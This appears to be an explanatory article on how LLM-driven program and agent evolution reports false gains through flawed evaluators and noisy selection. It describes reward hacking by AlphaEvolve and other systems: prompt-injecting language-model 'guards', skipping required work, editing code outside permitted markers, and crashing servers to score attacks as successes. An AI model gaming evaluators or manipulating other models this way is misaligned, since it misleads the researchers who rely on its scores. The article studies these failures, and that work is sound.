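Comparing squared values avoids square roots, which often cannot be written as fractions. The packing passes all 429 checks, including those for the sides of the square. Its radii sum to 2.635983085, which matches the best entry in Packomania, a public table of record packings.

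The reported sums for ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve are higher than this. The tolerance is a much more likely explanation than packings better than any in the table. The excess is about 0.0000002 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0000026 for ThetaEvolve, well within what their evaluators allow, and ThetaEvolve's strict result agrees with Agarwal's to eight decimal places. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026), in a competition entry for ShinkaEvolve, report 2.63598325 and call it a new record. It beats AlphaEvolve's packing, but the excess over 2.63598308 probably comes from the tolerance too.

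The same problem affects a comparison within ThetaEvolve. The best run that trained the model scored 2.6359857, and the best run without training scored 2.6359834. Both exceed the strict record, so the difference probably reflects how fully each program used the tolerance. The averages over three runs, 2.6359840 with training and 2.6359541 without, differ by more than the tolerance alone can explain.

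A program can gain from the tolerance without any attempt to exploit it. For example, Lange and colleagues describe how ShinkaEvolve's winning program refines its packings with SLSQP, a standard numerical optimiser. Such optimisers treat a condition as met once the violation is tiny. Wang and colleagues sensibly name the tolerant version as a separate problem. The gain becomes misleading when someone compares a tolerant score with a strict one to more decimal places than the tolerance supports.

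Nobody knows whether the record packing is the best possible. Agarwal also proved, partly with interval arithmetic, that no packing can score above 2.71692. This limit can be used to identify impossible scores, just as a chip's minimum running time can be used to identify impossible kernel timings. It would rule out 26 stacked circles with a score of 13, but it is far too loose to reveal an error in the sixth decimal place.

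### A scoring formula for a different problem

Exact arithmetic does not help if the evaluator calculates the wrong quantity. Wang and colleagues found such an error in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for a problem about autoconvolutions, which combine a function with a shifted and reversed copy of itself. The aim is to make the autoconvolution's largest absolute value as small as possible relative to the function's total. The evaluator instead calculated the absolute value of the largest value, so it ignored large negative values.

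A function with two steps, of heights 3 and −2, has an autoconvolution with the values 9, −12 and 4. The largest absolute value is 12, but AlphaEvolve's code would use 9. The formula then gives a score of 36 instead of the correct 48, and lower scores are better. A search can exploit this by making the negative values larger in magnitude, since the code does not penalize them.

AlphaEvolve had reported an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557 on this problem. Under the corrected formula, the functions behind both figures score substantially higher. Wang raised the mismatch with Tao on the project's public page in November 2025. The 1.4557 figure is best read as a result on a related but unintended problem.

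Wang and colleagues could score the function again without repeating the search because the researchers had published it. Mathematical constructions have this advantage over evolved software, since a packing or a step function is a fixed list of numbers that anyone can check with a better verifier years later.

### Language models inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two problems in which the evolved program could query a language model during evaluation. Each candidate required many calls, so they used very cheap models. In both cases, AlphaEvolve exploited the models' weaknesses.

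The first problem was a game in which a program had to guess a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money. The program could pay 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to send a simple question to an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. It could also pay 10 units to consult a second model without that access, for instance to write code to search for the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions, which reduced the chance of overfitting or a lucky score.

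Early programs asked reasonable questions, such as whether the function was periodic. The oracle, a cheap model, had instructions never to reveal the function completely, but certain phrasings led it to restate the function while explaining its answer. A leak used 10 units and was worth 1,000, so the best programs were soon those that got one fastest.

The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and turned every other reply into "yes". This blocked the leak because the program never saw the explanation, but it also made the game harder in a way they hadn't wanted. The cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially to difficult questions about complicated functions, and a one-word reply included no reasoning that might reveal the mistake. If each answer were right 90% of the time, a program that relied on ten answers would get all ten right only about a third of the time. The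 second model also wrote unreliable search code. The evolved programs still beat a version of the game without language models, but they were less dependable than the researchers had hoped.

The second problem was a logic puzzle with three doors that hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards in front of the doors, one always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions and then had to open a door. The evaluator tested each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored it by the average prize. Opening a door at random would earn $70 on average.

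AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes. The strategy is to ask a guard how he would answer some other question, phrased so that even a liar reveals the truth. It would have earned $110 every time if the guards had followed their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards could not reliably work through such a convoluted question.

AlphaEvolve first made the wording clearer, which raised the average to $94. It then used prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. The questions increasingly urged the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully. The average rose to $96, $98, $103 and finally the full $110.

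The evaluator mis-scored both the first strategy and the last, giving $83 to a program that had solved the puzzle and $110 to one that would fail with guards who kept to their roles. A researcher who saw only the scores would have concluded that the final program was the first to find the perfect strategy. The clearer wording is harder to classify, but it kept to the puzzle's rules and helped the guards follow theirs, so it seems fair to call it an adaptation to a poor evaluator rather than an exploit.

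The evidence of deliberate targeting is better here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its markers. Comments in the generated code identified the guard models as the main obstacle, and AlphaEvolve's text proposed attacking the simulation instead of working within the puzzle's rules. Georgiev and colleagues report no repair for this game. Restricting the answers to yes or no would not help, because the guards already answered that way and the manipulation was in the questions.

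### The olympiad tiling program

One program in the study had a perfect score but failed on many inputs, even though its evaluator had no such flaw. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n by n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple construction uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a 36 by 36 grid needs 45 tiles, while the simple construction uses 70.

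Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every n, but they scored the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of them on other values of n, it used the minimum number of tiles for some and more than the minimum for others.

This is overfitting rather than an exploit, because the tilings were valid and the evaluator counted the tiles correctly. Scoring other values of n would expose the weakness immediately, but more precise arithmetic would make no difference. The weakness doesn't matter for the olympiad question, because the grid's side length is 2,025, which is 45 squared.

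## What exploits appeared in systems and machine-learning research?

Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical exploits relied on conditions that a verifier tested too loosely. In three other projects, the evaluator did not check an important condition at all, so greater precision or more test cases would not have helped. One program balanced the load on a group of processors by skipping most of the work. Another was meant to compress a language model's memory but removed nothing. In the third, a search for prompts that get past safety measures produced some that crashed the test servers.

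### Balancing the load by dropping experts

Many large language models use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. The model therefore uses only a fraction of its parts at a time, as Cheng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs, but some experts receive far more tokens than others, so one GPU can be overloaded while the rest wait for it. To prevent this, operators usually copy the busy experts and divide their tokens among the copies, or replicas.

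In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, evolved a program that decides how many replicas each expert gets and which GPU holds each one. They started with a load balancer published by DeepSeek and used the open-source systems OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA.

The evaluator ran each candidate in a 168-line simulator and gave equal weight to balance and speed in the final score. The balance factor is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfectly even load scores 1. Speed was measured by how long the program took to rearrange the experts. *SeaEvo* (2026) reproduces a version of the task prompt with the same two goals.

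One candidate achieved a high balance factor by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, leaving only 3% in use. Cheng and colleagues describe the exploit only briefly and don't say how they noticed it. To see how it could work, suppose four experts receive 60, 20, 10 and 10 tokens, and each of two GPUs has room for two replicas.

| Placement | Tokens on GPU 1 | Tokens on GPU 2 | Balance factor |
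|---|---|---|---|
| One replica of every expert | 60 + 10 = 70 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 50 / 70 = 0.71 |
| Four replicas of the busiest expert | 15 + 15 = 30 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 30 / 30 = 1.00 |

In the second placement, the 40 tokens meant for the other three experts cannot be routed to them. The placement still gets a perfect score if the simulator ignores those tokens, as the reported exploit seems to require. A real model run this way would fail on much of its input.

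The score did not require every expert to keep at least one replica. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by adding this requirement. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which uses a later version of the task, lists it as a constraint.

Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits program evolution partly because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking whether a load balancer schedules all its assigned tasks. That check is easy because it only has to count replicas, but the original evaluator didn't include it. The program that scheduled three of 300 database transactions in the experiments by Oved and colleagues exploited a similar omission.

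The published result probably doesn't depend on the exploit. The best evolved program took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for an unpublished program from a leading AI company, and its balance factor was about the same. Dropping experts would probably raise the balance factor. The speedup came mainly from replacing a slow loop with operations on whole arrays and from assigning the experts in a zigzag pattern.

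Another search on the same task suggests why the evaluator has to enforce the rule. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reproduces the lessons that a language model recorded during the search. Under "What Didn't Work", the model listed the rule of one replica per expert, because it had led to "infeasible allocations". *SpecEvo* (2026) explains that the number of replicas is fixed in advance. In the example above, a program might first give three replicas to the busiest expert and one to the second. Giving one to each of the other two experts would then bring the total to six, when there is room for only four.

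A program can avoid this by giving every expert one replica first and then distributing the rest. So the rule is workable whenever there are at least as many places as experts, and the recorded lesson probably reflects a poor implementation. But if the rule exists only in the candidate's code, a search can discard it whenever programs without it score higher.

Cheng and colleagues also saw exploits on other tasks, and they saw them more often when the language model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. In a task about teams of language-model agents, some candidates scored high by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

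### A compression program that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token. It uses these lists, together called the KV cache, each time it generates another token. For a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model. One way to save memory is to discard the entries for less important tokens as soon as the model has read the prompt.

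In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better rules for choosing which tokens to keep in the cache. Each candidate had one function that scored the tokens and another that used the scores to select them. The evaluator ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with the reduced cache on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. Candidates that did well enough on a small sample went on to a larger one. Their final score was a quarter of the first result plus three quarters of the second.

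The score measured accuracy but not memory use. The researchers intended every candidate to remove the same share of the tokens, which would have made accuracy alone a reasonable way to rank them. But the evaluator did not check how many tokens a candidate had removed.

Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 88% to be removed, which leaves a budget of k = 120. The selection function should end with this line:

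`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The argpartition function rearranges the positions of all 1,000 tokens so that the 120 with the highest scores come last. The slice `[-k:]` then takes those 120 positions. In two of the four runs in one series, the language model dropped `[-k:]`, so the result contained all 1,000 positions. The surrounding code treated this result as the list of tokens to keep, so it removed none.

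Both programs scored 95.6, while the model with no compression scored 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, since even their best method lost about 11 points when it removed 88% of the tokens. They inspected which tokens the programs had kept and found that it was all of them. They then added one line to the evaluator:

`assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget`

In the example, this line compares 1,000 with 120 and rejects the program. The researchers also restored the missing `[-k:]` in both programs and retested them on the full benchmark. FRC is the method the paper recommends, and ChunkKV is an older method designed by people.

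| Method | Score with 88% of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| FRC | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV | 69.2 |
| First exploiting program, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second exploiting program, repaired | 27.0 |

The two programs had looked equally good while they kept every token, because token scores don't affect the result when nothing is removed. One program's scoring rule turned out to be far worse than the other's. After the exploit appeared, the search therefore could not select for good scoring rules over useless ones among the programs that used it.

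The exact length check does not suit methods such as FRC, which keep tokens in blocks of 20, because the budget may not be a whole number of blocks. For these methods, the evaluator requires a non-empty list of distinct, valid positions, with the same length for every prompt in a batch. A list of all 1,000 positions would satisfy these rules, so a candidate could keep every token if it can change the code that sets the number of blocks. It would be safer to cap the number of tokens kept at the budget, rounded up to a whole block.

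### The failure at iteration 1264

Poudel and colleagues also ran a longer search of 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks. This time they placed the selection function outside the EVOLVE-BLOCK markers, the comments that enclose the code the language model may change.

At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 when set to remove 83% of the tokens, within about half a point of FRC. At iteration 1264, a new program had the highest score, 95.6. Its selection function was again missing `[-k:]`, even though the function was outside the markers.

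OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers. Its default prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits didn't check whether the text being replaced lay between them. An edit could therefore change any part of the file. Earlier in the run, another edit had cut a supposedly protected data structure from 22 fields to five. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, by contrast, describes the code around the editable block as immutable.

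Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule. They also recommend that the evaluator check for outputs that are the wrong length or include every token.

The length check seems more important than enforcing the markers. In the first two failures, the selection function was apparently editable, so enforcing the markers would not have prevented them. A working length check would have caught all three. It is unclear whether the check was active during the long run. The paper lists that run among those with the stricter rules, but also attributes the failure to a requirement that the evaluator did not enforce. The check was probably missing or not working, since the program scored 95.6.

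The researchers reported the program from iteration 1073 as the run's real result and discarded the later score. They had planned to compare three long runs, but the other two stalled, so they could not check whether the search would find such a good program again. FRC came from a separate run that started with a rule based on published methods. That rule already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only about 0.2.

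The missing `[-k:]` may well have been an ordinary bug, since it is an easy mistake and the language model was fairly small and ran without its reasoning mode.

### Probes for Gemini

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect some property of the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to build probes that could detect whether a user was asking Google's Gemini model for help with a cyberattack. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check the prompt.

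Probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones, where harmless text may surround a harmful request. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a simple program for an attention probe, which gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

The evaluator multiplied the rate of each type of error by a weight and used the largest result as the score to minimize. The weight was 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for missed attacks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore counted as much as missing 5% of attacks, since both come to 0.2.

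Kramár and colleagues use "environmental robustness" to mean an evaluator's ability to keep giving meaningful scores under the pressure of a long search. They met two common problems, the first of which was noise. A probe's training starts from random values, and some of these happen to give better results. The researchers believe a large early drop in error came partly from such luck. They trained each candidate several times to reduce the noise.

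The second problem they report is reward hacking, which occurred in a separate search. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a language model that disguises harmful requests, to test their defences against stronger attacks. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced instructions that led to extremely long requests, which crashed the servers running the model under attack. The evaluator counted the lack of a reply as a successful attack.

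The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failure, which they say "mitigated" the problem. The original rule resembles the detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, which treated missing markers as a sign of honest tool use. In both cases, breaking something the evaluator depended on counted as success.

Under the paper's stricter final definition, a successful attack must get past the monitor and produce a reply that a grading model judges at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. A crashed server cannot meet the second condition. By this measure, AlphaEvolve made a modest but more believable gain, raising the success rate from 20% to 26%.

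### How the evolved probe did on new data

The search for probe designs produced a better probe, but the gain was smaller on test data than during the search. The table compares AlphaEvolve's final design with the attention probe it started from.

| Result on test data | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% |
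| False alarms on long, harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 11.28% |

The overall error fell by a little over a quarter. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise in the evaluation, but other differences may have contributed. They retrained the probe on a different mix of data, changed the error weights after the search, and deliberately used test prompts unlike those in the validation set.

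The largest improvement was on attacks in long prompts, which the search's score included. The score did not include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so getting worse at detecting them did not lower a probe's score. The new probe missed nearly five times as many existing jailbreaks as the starting probe did. This isn't an exploit, since the new probe did detect more attacks of the kinds it was scored on.

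Luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their training results, AlphaEvolve's design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time. The design performed about as well as their best hand-designed probes. On a set of public text-classification tasks with another model, it only matched the attention probe, scoring 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The gain therefore seems to be mostly on data unlike the training data.

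### The requirement that nobody tested

All three exploits broke a requirement that people took for granted and the evaluator didn't test. A load balancer has to place every expert, a compression program has to remove something, and an attack on a language model has to get an answer. An engineer writing the program by hand would be unlikely to break any of these rules on purpose, which may be why nobody thought to write them down.

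The omissions probably went unnoticed because the starting points already met the requirements that the evaluators failed to check. The original selection function included `[-k:]`, so it kept the right number of tokens and the evaluator seemed to work. DeepSeek's load balancer presumably placed every expert, and attack prompts of ordinary length would have received replies. The search could then change the parts that met these requirements without lowering the score.

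Each missing rule was simple to add once the researchers had found the exploit. But Kramár and colleagues found that such surprising failures were common, and each new rule covers only the omission that prompted it.

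## How much of a reported gain survives a better evaluation?

The exploits described so far are known because somebody noticed an odd score and wrote about it, so they can't show how common false gains are. To find out, researchers would have to rescore many published gains with a better evaluator. No such survey of program evolution seems to exist.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent, a survey of agent evolution. Agent evolution also proposes, scores and selects candidates while the language model stays frozen, but it mostly evolves the text the model receives, such as prompts, written advice (called skills) and notes from earlier tasks. Some versions evolve the harness, the code that connects the model to its tools.

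### One sentence in place of an evolved prompt

Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. For nine, they used prompts and skills released with two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. For the other three, they evolved their own. They ran the tests on GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers first tested whether a single instruction could explain a gain. A language model flagged the instructions in each evolved text that might have been responsible. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule and added it to the otherwise unchanged original prompt. The score with this prompt is the one-rule result. Across the 27 model-benchmark pairs with a reported gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

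In SpreadsheetBench, the model writes code to edit a workbook. The released grader read formula cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Evolution raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 35.3 to 73.7. Adding only a rule to write computed values and never formulas raised it to 75.2.

In the second test, the researchers repaired the grader and rescored the same evolved texts. The table shows five of the results, in percentage points.

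| Benchmark and model | Flaw in the released evaluation | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | Formulas count as empty | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPT-5.4 nano | Only a bare integer counts | 55.3 | 54.7 | 1.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | One answer option is always right | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
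| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents), GPT-5.6 Luna | The prompt omits the official instruction to give a bare value | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | 13.6 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

Zeng and colleagues found flaws like these in eight of the twelve benchmarks. Across the 22 pairs they re-scored, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Six pairs kept a gain of more than 5 points, all on HotpotQA or SpreadsheetBench.

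That median excludes the four benchmarks in which the researchers found no flaw. If the gains on those benchmarks are assumed to survive in full, the median gain over all 34 pairs falls from 11.5 points to 2.9. This is still a large loss, but the first pair of figures overstates how widespread the losses were.

One of the four is IFBench, which uses code to check whether a model has followed precise instructions. Gains on this benchmark grew under stricter grading, based only on the model's original response, so a stricter evaluator doesn't always shrink a gain. The gains were small to begin with, between 2.7 and 3.8 points, which is about as large as the noise in a single run.

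The one-rule test is weaker evidence than the repair, because a real improvement can also fit in one sentence. The benchmark PUPA tests whether a model keeps a user's private details out of requests to an outside service. A one-sentence rule against copying such details is good advice, and it recovers about the whole gain. The test can also miss a shortcut if evolution has improved the shortcut's wording. On LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the always-correct option in 27% of the relevant questions with the one-sentence rule, and in 92% with the evolved skill, which also included arguments for that choice.

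### Right answers that graders rejected

Most of these flaws differ from those in GPU kernel tests, where a kernel that returns leftover memory gets credit for work it has not done. The AIME grader marked correct answers wrong when it could not parse their format. Repairing it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score before evolution from 32.0 to 85.8, so the model had already been solving most of the problems.

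The evolved prompt still fits the definition of an evaluation exploit, since the model solves hardly any more problems with it. But a user who gets the right answer in a different format loses little. LiveMathematicianBench is closer to the kernel cases. In 85 of its questions, one option states that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer every time, so a model can choose it without doing any mathematics.

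For this reason, the fall from 17.6 to 0.8 applies mainly to graders that compare short text answers and can't be carried over to kernels or circle packings.

### Evolution with repaired graders

Re-scoring old prompts doesn't show whether evolution would have found real gains if the grader had been sound from the start, so Zeng and colleagues reran the evolution with the repaired graders. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, the methods that evolve text gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8. On HotpotQA, GEPA gained between 3.5 and 8.9 points.

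An incomplete repair of LiveMathematicianBench left it exploitable. The researchers changed the questions used during evolution so that the leaked option was right only half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash normally answered about 34% of these questions correctly, so choosing the leaked option would still raise its score. It gained 5.2 points with GEPA, all on questions that contained that option.

The SpreadsheetBench runs suggest that searches find shortcuts readily because the gains are large enough to stand out from chance. With the faulty grader, writing values in place of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. With the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, because the grader's spreadsheet software could not evaluate some functions. On the 39 tasks that guided the search, 6 points is two or three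 tasks, which is hard to tell from chance. Only two of the twelve newly evolved texts still included the shortcut.

The hypothesis in the paper's title is that a noisy search can build only on improvements large enough to distinguish from noise, and a shortcut that works on nearly every task is often the largest one available.

### The best of many noisy scores

A search can report a false gain even if its evaluator has no flaw to exploit. Suppose that 100 candidates would each solve 50% of the tasks in the long run, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The search keeps the highest score, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 points. The search will therefore typically report about 52.5%, even though all the candidates are equally good.

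Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n independent, normally distributed errors, measured in standard deviations:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 100, ln(ln n) is 1.527, the bracket is 1.258, and its fourth power is 2.50.

| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score, with an error of one point |
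|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where the option with the best forecast tends to disappoint.

The amount by which the best candidate's score overstates its true performance grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the standard error of the scores. For a program that passes half its tests, the standard error is about 50/√m percentage points, where m is the number of independent tests. Reducing it to one point therefore takes 2,500 tests. With 16 tests it is 12.5 points, and the best of 100 equally good candidates would score about 31 points too high.

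A fresh re-test removes the inflation. The search chose the winner partly because the error in its first test was high, but the error in a new test is independent of that choice and averages zero, so the expected score returns to 50%. A single re-test can still be off by about a percentage point in either direction, and averaging four re-tests halves that error.

If the winner was lucky in which tasks the evaluator contained, researchers need to re-test it on new tasks, because the old ones would favour it again. If they re-test the ten best candidates and report the highest new score, they are selecting again, which can raise the reported score by up to 1.5 points.

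Candidates usually differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has standard deviation s and measurement error has standard deviation e, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average that is real is s² / (s² + e²). With 100 candidates and s = e = 1, the winner appears 3.5 points better than average but is really about 1.8 points better. With s = 3 and e still 1, it appears 7.9 points better, and 7.1 of those points are real.

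### Inflation in actual searches

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) use a version of this model. They let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, then compared the score that guided each search with accuracy on 600 unused questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when 16 questions guided the search, and 1 to 5 points too high when 256 did.

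Hu and Tang saw the same effect in GEPA. With 16 questions, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on sorting questions by type, when the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, it reported 18.8 points, when the real gain was 1.2. Nobody could have told from the search's own scores how much of each gain was real. In their own loops, Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias. It also cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

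Zeng and colleagues tested two methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The scores recorded during the searches rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the researchers tested the same versions eight times each, the changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Noise also made the searches worse at choosing between candidates. When they averaged 16 tests per candidate in SkillOpt-Lite, the mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%.

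A re-test can also reverse a comparison between search methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched, without a language model, for reward settings for a reinforcement-learning agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best candidate from an adaptive search scored 0.707, against 0.610 for the best from random sampling. When re-tested with new random seeds, the adaptive search's three finalists all scored lower, the best at 0.596, while those from random sampling all scored higher, the best at 0.632.

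### What new tasks do not expose

Retesting on new tasks from the same benchmark removes the effect of luck, but a shortcut may work on the new tasks too. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the formatting of the problem reports and the order of the fields in tool outputs. On 21 unseen programming tasks, these changes cut one evolved harness's gain over its starting version from 8.57 points to 3.81. Another harness, evolved to withstand such changes, kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain. The first harness's loss is equivalent to one task out of 21, so the test is useful, but this result is weak evidence of how often gains depend on formatting.

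*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studies software tests evolved to expose faulty programs. Evolution seemed to add about 11 to 13 points when a single reference program decided which detections counted. Checking the detections against a panel of accepted programs reduced the gain to zero or slightly less on the development problems and to about 2 points on outside ones. Adding one program to the original reference was enough to reveal most of the inflation.

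### Luck between runs

Many program-evolution tasks have evaluators that always give the same program the same score. This removes measurement error, but the language model still proposes different programs in each run, so one search can do much better than another.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evolution or Illusion?* using the search methods OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each method 40 times, for 200 rounds per run, on three systems tasks and two mathematical ones, always with the same language model. They calculated the expected best score for every number of runs and rounds up to those limits.

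The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places at low cost, EvoX ranked last with one run, scoring 0.00119, and first with the best of forty runs, scoring 0.00182. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Adding rounds to each run often helped less than adding runs. AdaEvolve, for example, did best on the transaction-scheduling task with only 40 rounds per run.

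The title's "illusion" applies better to the ranking of methods than to the programs. A good Cloudcast program from a lucky run is still good, because it will get the same score if evaluated again. But one run is not enough to conclude that one method searches better than another. Such conclusions are common in agent evolution too. Zeng and colleagues found no error bars in any of 171 published comparisons, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points.

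Extra runs also gave exploits more chances to appear. The scheduler described earlier, which scheduled only three of 300 transactions, came from AdaEvolve, where two of forty runs used that trick. At that rate, one run has a 5% chance of finding it and three runs have about a 15% chance. OpenEvolve's best program dropped only about 45 transactions, all from one of the three workloads, and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386. A reader who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect either program.

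The exploit probably also decided the ranking for single runs. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 over forty runs, the highest of the three. If both exploiting runs scored around 21,277, as the best one did, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. Averaging over many runs therefore does not reliably protect a ranking from false scores that are five times too high.

### Gains that hold up

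Several gains survived a better evaluation, and in some cases researchers could identify the cause. On HotpotQA, the model found about 10 percentage points more of the articles it needed when it used GEPA's prompts. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite harness code raised the scores of the two stronger models by 16 to 32 points. The original harness kept only the last two steps of each task in memory, and fixing that alone gained 29 points in one run. The fix made the agent better, although it resembled a shortcut in being a single change that helped most tasks.

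For program search itself, the best evidence comes from hidden test cases. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave several methods the same budget of 600,000 tokens on each of 40 programming-contest problems and scored the final programs on cases withheld from the searches. Repeatedly revising programs in response to test results scored 133 points higher than writing many separate programs and keeping the best. This gain can't come from overfitting to the public cases or from lucky scores on them.

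The improved program did not come from an evolutionary archive. Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402, slightly below the 1,426 for separate programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also finds that simple methods are competitive with elaborate ones in several domains. A program can be a real improvement even when the search method gets too much credit for it.

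Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that whether evolving a harness beats repeated attempts depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench, evolving a harness raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 69.7%, but making five separate attempts and keeping one that passed the tests reached 82.0%. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on the same budget.

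As described earlier, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains largely carried over to a second benchmark, and 95.9% of CompoundingKernel's new best results passed its robustness check.

### Can anyone estimate a rate of false gains?

For text answers that a program grades by matching, Zeng and colleagues' results include 21 gains of more than 10 points, and 13 of them lost more than half their size after the evaluation was repaired. This is a rough rate for large gains only, because the researchers picked these gains for their size. The 21 gains are also not independent, since the three models often used the same evolved prompt. Smaller gains may be less likely to come from shortcuts, but they are harder to tell from noise.

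Zeng and colleagues say their experiments do not settle the question for program evolution, where scoring is often repeatable and uses few resources. For systems tasks, how common exploits appear depends on whether one counts tasks, runs or winning programs. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, one task in five had a known exploit. On that task, at least three of 120 runs (2.5%) used it, as did the winning programs of two of the three methods. Researchers usually publish the winner, so the share of winning programs is closer to what a reader of papers would see, though it comes from a single task.

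The data on GPU kernels are better, but there is no common measure across studies. CompoundingKernel's 1.8% failure rate describes one well-guarded system, and Sakana's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 because tasks were removed. Neither figure shows what share of published kernel speedups are false.

Nobody has published a rate at which reported gains in mathematical constructions survive a better evaluation, but readers have less need of one because they can check a published construction directly.

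## What can be closed off before a search starts?

Researchers made most of the repairs described so far after finding an exploit. They can also block many exploits in advance by limiting what a candidate can change, what it can read and what the evaluator will accept from it. But these limits hinder the search, because the freedom and feedback that make exploits possible also help it find better programs.

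### What a candidate can change

Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the language model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. They give no rates, but they describe cases from two tasks.

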